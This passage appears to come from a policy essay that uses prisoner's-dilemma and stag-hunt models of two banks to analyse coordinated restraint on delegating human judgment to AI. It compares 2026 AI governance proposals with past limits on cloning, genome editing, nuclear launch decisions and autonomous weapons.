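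If B keeps its officers, A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by delegating, because its quicker, cheaper decisions win customers from B. If B delegates, A earns 1 by keeping its officers and 2 by delegating. A therefore earns more by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both banks delegate and earn 2, when both could have earned 3 by keeping their officers. They earn less because competition forces them to pass the savings on to borrowers once neither has a cost advantage, and because neither has anyone left to catch the system's mistakes.

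Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who values her officers' judgment still loses money if only her bank protects it, and she has little reason to rely on a promise from the other bank, which would profit by breaking it.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose the banks agree that any bank caught delegating will pay 2. Delegating gains a bank exactly 1 in either column, so the expected penalty must exceed 1, which requires a chance of detection above 50%. If an inspector catches only 40% of violators, a lone delegator still earns 3.2 on average, more than the 3 it would earn by keeping the agreement. A penalty of 10 would work with any chance of detection above 10%. Regulators can therefore make up for poor monitoring with heavier fines, until the fine would ruin the bank or a court would refuse to impose it.

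AI companies describe their own position in much the same terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competitive dynamics joint most severe of all 24 risks, with a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. They were thinking of companies and states that rush out unsafe systems, but a bank that replaces its loan officers with AI because its rival did is under the same kind of pressure.

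### When trust is enough

The dilemma depends on a bank earning 4 when it alone delegates. Suppose instead that it earns only 2, because it loses enough borrowers who want a person to hear their case to cancel out its savings. The bank that keeps its officers still earns only 1, because it now pays alone for training new officers, a cost the two banks used to share.

A bank that expects its rival to keep human judgment now earns 3 by doing the same and 2 by delegating, so it needs no threat of a fine. A bank that expects its rival to delegate should still delegate, because that earns 2 instead of 1. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them chases a hare. If A thinks B will keep human judgment with probability q, A expects 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from keeping it too. Delegating earns 2 for certain, so keeping human judgment is better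 whenever q is above one half. A public promise might be enough to raise q above that level.

Trust can also grow when the banks face the same choice every year. With the original numbers, a bank that delegates first gains 1 in the first year. If its rival then delegates too and never goes back, the bank earns 2 instead of 3 in every later year. The bank does better by holding off if it values a dollar of profit next year at more than 50 cents today. But this deterrent works only if the rival notices the breach, so monitoring is still necessary.

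Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a company can change the incentives by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that these companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and the benefit depends on people being able to see the practice. A hospital might attract doctors by letting them keep making diagnoses, since doctors would hear about it. But a baker seeking a loan usually doesn't know how banks decide, so she can't favor one where a person reads her file.

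Medicine probably resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the stag hunt for now. The clinicians in the trial Bjerre cites were more accurate with AI, so a hospital that used it while others held back would have an advantage. Lending could be either, depending on how many borrowers care who judges them.

### What the parties have to agree on

Coordinated restraint requires a definition of the restricted use, and "delegating judgment" is too imprecise because delegation is a matter of degree. A workable clause might require a loan officer to record a view on every small-business application before seeing the system's recommendation, and to sign every refusal. An inspector could check both. But a bank could then replace the recommendation with a "risk summary" that omits relevant facts, such as nearby roadworks, and still comply while the system does much of the judging. A definition broad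 enough to cover summaries would also cover much harmless software. Drafters have to choose whether to risk a definition that is too narrow or one that is too broad.

The agreement also has to include everyone who could profit by staying out. If a third bank opens in the town and delegates, the other two lose customers to it and have a reason to abandon the deal. AI development already faces this difficulty. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. Lending is easier to coordinate because a bank generally needs a licence, and a legislature can bind every licence holder. But the people with most to gain from restraint may have no say in the agreement. Saeri and colleagues' experts judged AI users and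 the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

Coordinated restraint requires someone able and willing to punish violations. A regulator can fine a bank or withdraw its licence. States have no regulator above them, so they often threaten to respond in kind. This works badly for delegated judgment, because a country that replaced its own judges with machines to retaliate against another country for doing so would mostly harm its own citizens.

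Coordinated restraint would also require exceptions for emergencies, research, and places with no qualified people. Violators could use any of these as an excuse. For example, if banks may delegate decisions to AI when they are short of staff, a bank could dismiss its officers to qualify.

Finally, the parties need a condition for ending the limit, and they can't choose one without agreeing on what the limit is for. If they want to protect loan officers' skill, they could lift it once a trial shows that officers who have used AI for a year judge as well unaided as officers who haven't. If they believe borrowers are owed a decision by a person, such a result wouldn't be a reason to lift it. An expiry date with a vote on renewal postpones the dispute for a few years, which may be the best the parties can do if their reasons for restraint differ.

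### Why it is easier to watch training than use

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and power companies know how much electricity they use. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track where they go. Training is therefore conspicuous for now, but it won't always be, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

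A trained model is a file that people can copy. Many developers publish their models' parameters, and a business can run such an open-weight model on its own equipment without telling anyone. Even an inspector with full access to the equipment would have trouble determining whether someone had delegated a judgment to the model. An officer reviewing an application can enter the same request, "assess this application", whether he wants a second opinion or intends to adopt the model's answer. The difference is in how he uses the answer, and much of that is thinking the inspector can't observe.

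Institutions leave evidence of whether their staff still exercise judgment. A bank's software can record how long an officer had each file open and how often he departed from the AI's recommendation. If he approved 40 recommendations after 20 seconds each, nobody judged those applications. Rejected applicants can also complain, and employees can report their managers. These signs are useful until banks learn which ones inspectors check, and then officers may leave files open without reading them.

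Inspections also cost money, and the rarer they are, the larger the fine must be to deter violations. If a regulator visits 2% of banks each year and always spots a violation, the fine has to exceed 50 times what a bank gains in a year by delegating.

Coordinated restraint can't practically cover private use. To stop a man from letting a chatbot decide whether he should leave his wife, someone would have to read his conversations, along with those of more than a billion other people. That intrusion would be far worse than the dependence it was meant to prevent, and he could still run an open-weight model at home. Companies can, however, measure private use in aggregate, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. These measurements could show whether dependence is growing, and a company could redesign its chatbot in response.

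### What the proposals of 2026 would restrain

Most proposals for restraint in 2026 concerned how fast companies build powerful models. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world currently "lacks" these tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports 1,224 signatures and stresses that the letter calls for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

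Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. A year earlier, he had said he worried about people relying on AI for every decision. The letter doesn't address that concern, and slower development would affect such reliance only indirectly, by giving people more time to notice their habits.

Amodei has gone further than the letter. In June he wanted the release of a frontier model "blocked or reversed" if it didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would restrain deployment in the literal sense, but the officer could still click "agree" forty times a day with a lending model that had passed every test for biological weapons and loss of control.

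The legislation that Amodei outlined in November has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, far shorter than the one Amodei would ask of everyone. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. None of the five parts limits which decisions a customer may leave to a model.

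Dario Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Still, by early December members of Congress were discussing three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's version would require approval before any release.

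The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, relies on the companies themselves and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor, and a committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord provides a way to detect violations but no penalty for them, which is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. Its audits are also poorly aimed for restraining deployment, because an auditor who checks whether a model breaks into other companies' computers has no reason to ask whether a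 bank's staff read their files.

The Paris Call of 9 November has more signatories but lacks some of the most important governments and companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Developers promised ways to shut down models within their control, and all the signatories agreed to work on common evaluations and share information about serious incidents. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. If anything, the declaration encourages delegating judgment to AI, since it treats widespread adoption as a goal and safety as the means of earning the trust that adoption requires.

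UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to reserving a judgment for people. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that only humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that they "must always retain control over life-and-death decisions". He also repeated his request for talks on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was speaking about war, though the phrase "life-and-death decisions", read literally, would also cover decisions in intensive care.

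Campaigns against data centres would be the crudest way to restrain AI. In his speech *Master of Our Fate*, McCormick, the Republican senator from Pennsylvania, mentions New York's moratorium on the largest data centres (the first by any US state), a proposed national moratorium, and more than 300 local bans. Residents object mainly to higher power and water bills and to huge buildings near their homes. A shortage of data centres would make all computing more expensive, but assessing a loan application takes very little computing, so banks would probably pay slightly more and keep using AI for it. The shortage would first affect companies that train large models.

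Except for Guterres's appeal on weapons, these proposals do not address delegated judgment. Pope Leo's call for slower adoption is more relevant, but companies are not obliged to follow it.

### Cloning, edited embryos and launch orders

Governments and scientists have held back other technologies, with different degrees of success.

| | Human cloning | Heritable genome editing | Nuclear launch decisions | Autonomous weapons |
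|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Clear | Clear | Clear on the final order only | Disputed |
| Parties | Many states, no global treaty | Many states, no global treaty | United States and China | Major powers talk, none bound by a treaty |
| Monitoring | Genetic tests after birth | Genetic tests after birth | None | None agreed |
| Enforcement | National law | National law | None | None agreed |
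| Exceptions | Embryo research in some countries | Laboratory research in some countries | None stated | Disputed |
| Condition for ending | None in most laws | Scientists proposed about five years | None | None agreed |

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within a year the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol banning human cloning. Governments broadly opposed cloning babies, but a worldwide treaty failed because some insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Nobody has yet produced a confirmed cloned child. Law probably deserves only part of the credit, because a clinic would have little to gain from cloning one. Few parents want a clone, animal experiments suggest that many pregnancies would fail, and a genetic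 test would expose the clinic.

Heritable genome editing means making changes to an embryo's genes that later generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019 a group of scientists, including pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and found broad support among its people. They exempted laboratory research and treatments that patients can't pass on. No treaty followed, but their plan is still the best model here for making exceptions to a moratorium and ending it, because it sets conditions that must be met before anyone goes ahead. Such a moratorium may be harder to maintain than the ban on cloning, since some parents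 with inherited diseases have a strong reason to want the technique.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on any inspections or penalties. Perhaps they needed none, because neither country has much to gain from a machine that can start a nuclear war by mistake. But their statement does not cover the warning systems that inform the decision, and a president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning may have little choice but to accept it.

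In 1983, a satellite system showed Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, five American missiles on their way. He judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right, and the system had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A promise that a human will decide is worth much less if the human can't judge the system wrong and act on that judgment, as Petrov did.

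Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Diplomats have discussed them at the UN in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. They have struggled to agree on what counts as such a weapon and how much human control is enough. Autonomy offers a military advantage because a drone that doesn't need a radio link can keep flying when the enemy jams the signal. Whether the drone waits for a person's approval before attacking may depend on a software setting, which satellite images can't show. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a treaty.

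Of these cases, commercial delegation most closely resembles autonomous weapons, since the party that delegates gains an advantage and outsiders can't easily see it happen. This is discouraging, because efforts to restrain autonomous weapons have achieved the least. But banks and hospitals, unlike armies at war with each other, operate under national law, so a parliament could require that a person judge loan refusals without needing other countries' consent.

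### Guardians, missing doctors and rivals

A rule that stops adults, for their own good, from taking advice resembles the guardianship Kant criticised. This objection seems decisive against limits on private use, which supporters of restraint should be willing to give up anyway because nobody could enforce them. Rules for institutions are easier to justify because they restrict how a bank treats the baker rather than how she runs her own life. She may still prefer the machine, since it answers in a minute and a loan officer might know her ex-husband. The bank could let each applicant choose, but if nearly everyone chose the machine, the officers would lose their practice, and the few applicants who asked for a person would get one who no longer knew how to judge a loan. Preserving a real choice may therefore require sending some applications to officers whether or not the applicants asked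 for it. This would burden those applicants, and it needs a better defence than the claim that it is good for them.

The case against restraint is strongest where there is no human expert to protect. Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic, with no doctor within a day's travel, reaches the right diagnosis for 60 patients in 100, and for 88 with an AI system. A rule requiring a doctor's judgment would stop her from using the system, and 28 more patients in every 100 would get a wrong diagnosis. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit where Guterres spoke that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reports. Governments of countries with plenty of doctors should be cautious about setting such a rule for countries with few.

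An agreement could exempt places where no qualified person is available in time, unless the institution caused the shortage by dismissing people. Even a fair exemption might become permanent, because a health ministry whose clinics manage with AI has less reason to train doctors. The clinics' patients would still be right to prefer an accurate diagnosis now to a doctor in ten years. The ministry could spend some of the savings on training doctors, so that clinics could hire them later while patients still get diagnoses now.

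The usual objection to American restraint is competition with China. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, and McCormick warns that Chinese and Russian media encourage Americans to oppose data centres while Beijing subsidises the power for its own. The objection is strong for weapons and for training frontier models. It is much weaker for the baker's loan, because no Chinese bank is competing to make it, and the United States could let its laboratories develop AI as fast as they can while requiring a person to judge loan refusals. Some uses fall in between. If delegation made whole industries much more productive, a country that restricted it widely would eventually export less and have less to spend on its military, which is a reason to restrict few decisions and choose them carefully.

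Others suspect that companies ask for rules to burden their rivals. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei has advised governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible. Lawfare discusses bills that try to spare small developers by applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but adds that start-ups doubt this frees them from the burden. Exempting a small bank from keeping human judgment would also make it the lone delegator that earns 4, giving larger banks a reason to break the agreement or lobby against it. A better rule would make the burden grow with the number of decisions. For example, it could require an officer to judge one refusal in ten unaided, so that a small bank has few to do.

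Industry influence can also prevent rules, as Senator Chris Murphy complained in Munich. His complaint and Sacks's can both be right, because a company may oppose a rule for years and then, when the rule looks inevitable, support the version its competitors can least afford.

A more awkward objection is that the two banks' figures leave out the borrowers. If both banks delegate, their profits fall partly because loans become cheaper, so an agreement to keep human judgment could act as a cartel that keeps loans more expensive. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that it had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. Competitors who want to restrain delegation will usually be safer if a legislature or regulator imposes the rule. Borrowers will be safer too,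 since they can at least vote for the legislature.

### Restraint with fewer signatures

Professions already have much of what an agreement needs. They know who their members are, can investigate complaints and can take away a licence. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they may use generative AI but may not rely on it alone for work that calls for professional judgment. Its opinions don't bind the courts, though they influence the state bodies that discipline lawyers. "Professional judgment" is loosely defined, but lawyers are used to arguing about what it requires, and the rule doesn't require persuading any AI company or foreign government.

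Enforcement will be uneven. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Invented cases are easy to catch because anyone can look them up. A lawyer who adopts a chatbot's respectable strategy without thinking about it will probably never face a complaint. Professional norms may still influence that lawyer, since people follow many norms even when they wouldn't be punished for breaking them, out of pride or because colleagues would think less of them.

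Schools can go further, because teachers already decide how pupils work and adults accept limits on children that they would refuse for themselves. A school could have pupils write some essays in class and defend others aloud, so that the flatmate would have to say who appoints the experts. The two-bank problem can still arise, because a school that forbids chatbots puts its own pupils at a disadvantage if universities admit pupils on coursework marks. An examination board can remove most of the temptation by setting the same supervised tasks for every school that uses it, and one board is much easier to convince than an industry. The limit also ends when the pupil leaves school.

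Software companies can change how people delegate without forbidding it. A lending program could hide its recommendation until the officer has typed his own view and one reason for it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

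Their dislike is a commercial problem. A chatbot that asks a tired user what she thinks before it answers may lose her to one that doesn't, so its maker faces the prisoner's dilemma again. Business software is more promising, because the bank chooses the program and the officer has to use it. One large supplier could make "your view first" the default for hundreds of banks, and a bank that switched it off would leave a record that an inspector could find.
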